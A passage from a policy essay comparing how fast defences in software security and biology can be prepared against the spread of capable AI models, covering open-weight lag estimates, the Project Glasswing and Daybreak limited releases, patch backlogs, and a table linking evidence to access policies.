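These positions are compatible. Toner supports limited delays and DNA screening, and Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models. Nobody mentioned here argues against early model testing or stronger defences. They disagree about how long anyone can keep a capability scarce, and how much intrusion keeping it scarce would justify.

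### How long defences take

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the leading closed models in cyber attacks by 4 to 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gets a similar figure for GLM-5.3 from an index of cyber benchmarks compiled by Epoch AI. Either lag is long enough to repair a single software flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix. The whole process takes about two months.

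Handling thousands of flaws at once takes much longer. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and expected about 3,900 of the flaws it had flagged to be real and serious. It had told maintainers about 530 of them. Even if it had done all of that in the six and a half weeks since the launch in April, just reporting all 3,900 at that pace would take about eleven months. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they had no time to write fixes.

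Organisations also have to test and install the fixes that apply to them. Microsoft issued about 100 security fixes a month in 2025, but more than 5,100 in the first eleven months of 2026, including nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Attackers use few of the flaws that researchers find. Of about 95,000 catalogued in 2026, only around 200 were on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, so an organisation that cannot keep up can start with those.

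Attackers are getting faster too. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) mentions an operation, discovered by Google, in which an AI agent turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. Publishing a fix can therefore put users at risk if they are slow to install it. The same round-up describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that had exploited a flaw in VMware's server management software for more than two months before a fix existed. Developers also can't rely on keeping a flaw secret until they fix it. After the PHP leak in October, details of a serious Java flaw leaked in November, and Hackaday reports that the developers published fixes the same afternoon.

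Defences in biology take longer to prepare. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the first people outside trials received a vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. Laws can take longer still and may not last. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included rules on screening DNA orders, but his successor rescinded it in January 2025.

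No published study appears to have measured how long open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in biology, so the time needed to prepare defences can't be compared with a firm figure. If the lag were as short as in cyber attacks, it would be too short to set up a new vaccine programme or pass a new screening law. If an attacker also needed six months of laboratory work, defenders would have six more months. Governments can stockpile protective equipment and improve monitoring without knowing which virus is coming, so they can start before any model has the capability.

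### Why better models help defenders more in cyber

The company with the best model can search a program for flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The same model can write and test a repair within hours, and once the program's owner releases it, the flaw is gone for every user who installs the update. Some people therefore argue that defenders only need to keep their models ahead of those attackers have, since a newer model can protect against attacks that use an older one.

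In biology, a better model may help to design a vaccine, but people still have to test it for safety, manufacture it and vaccinate the public. Those steps take most of the time, and AI speeds them up much less than it does the design. Like the novice in the wet-laboratory trial, the defender still has to do physical work that better information cannot replace.

The advantage in cyber also has limits. Finding flaws now takes little effort, but deciding which reports are real and persuading busy volunteers to act on them still takes a lot. Help Net Security reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has begun to offer some customers patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished checking them. Those customers get patches sooner but risk installing a bad one. AI models also can't replace old hardware, and some connected devices stay in use for 20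 years.

### The limited releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to create a buffer by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public. Thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2* describes the first users as a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that about 150 organisations joined later, from more than 15 countries and from sectors such as power, water and health.

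After about a month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 400 of these. Independent firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that the model had rated serious, and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

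The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records by 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. The true number of fixes must be higher. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that another Anthropic page listed 421 patched findings in September, when the main record listed 202. Neither count includes most of what partners fixed in their own products, such as the 271 Firefox flaws. Even 442 is little more than 1% of the open-source findings.

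VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, points out in an openly sceptical post that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but a successful programme would also result in few exploited flaws, since the purpose was to repair them first. Most flaws are never exploited anyway. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier more fairly complains that Anthropic releases so few details that outsiders have to take too much on trust.

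OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives access in tiers. By June it had agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the tiers introduced in August. Most approved defenders get "Blue" access to general models with fewer restrictions. "Red" access, for people whose work includes writing exploits, adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of advanced requests in a test set, compared with 2% for the general model under Blue access. OpenAI checks users' identities and monitors what they do. Its own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which Google has since addressed. They also found more than 400 flaws in an operating system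 kernel, which had not yet been repaired.

OpenAI's figures for repairs look far better than Anthropic's. By June, people had marked more than 70,000 findings from its code-scanning tool as fixed, and OpenAI counts over 500,000 more that software judged to be fixed. These are the company's own counts and include minor flaws, and the tool uses models that many customers can buy. The main difference is that developers were scanning their own code. Anthropic also saw quick repairs when companies used its public Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Flaws in volunteer-run software take longer to fix, and OpenAI now pays security researchers to check reports and prepare fixes before they reach the maintainers.

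Anthropic's exclusive lead was short. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest short tasks by the end of April, and GLM-5.3 roughly matched it at writing exploits in August, after about four months. Most of the flaws found in open-source software were still unpatched at that point. Other people were also finding the same flaws. Findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's record rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, which suggests that a flaw kept private until it is patched will not stay private for long.

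The limited release therefore gave large companies a head start on fixing their own products, but it was too short for much of the volunteer-run software they depend on. A longer delay would have helped only if somebody had also paid for more people to check reports and write patches.

### Results that would favour each policy

The choice depends on quantities from every stage of the estimate.

| Policy | Results that would favour it | Evidence so far |
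|---|---|---|
| Lasting limits on access | AI makes many malicious novices capable of mass killing, training costs fall slowly, and defences take decades | No wet-laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, and rough estimates of a 2.4- to 4-fold yearly fall in training costs |
| A short delay used to prepare | The lag is at least as long as the most useful defences take | In cyber attacks, long enough for one flaw but not for the backlog |
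| Planning for wide availability | The lag shrinks to weeks, safeguards fail, and most attacks do limited damage | A cyber lag that fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, and many break-ins but no catastrophe |
| Controls on physical inputs | Most attempts still fail at a physical step when the advice is excellent | Few novices completed the laboratory tasks, though wrong advice was part of the reason |

The same research result can support different policies at different times. Suppose a new laboratory trial found that a frontier model enabled a fifth of science graduates to make a virus. If open-weight models were two years behind, the result would be a strong argument for maintaining that gap while governments set up screening and stockpiled protective equipment. If an equally capable model were already available to download, limits on access could do little about that capability, and the result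 would be an argument for spending on screening and equipment immediately.
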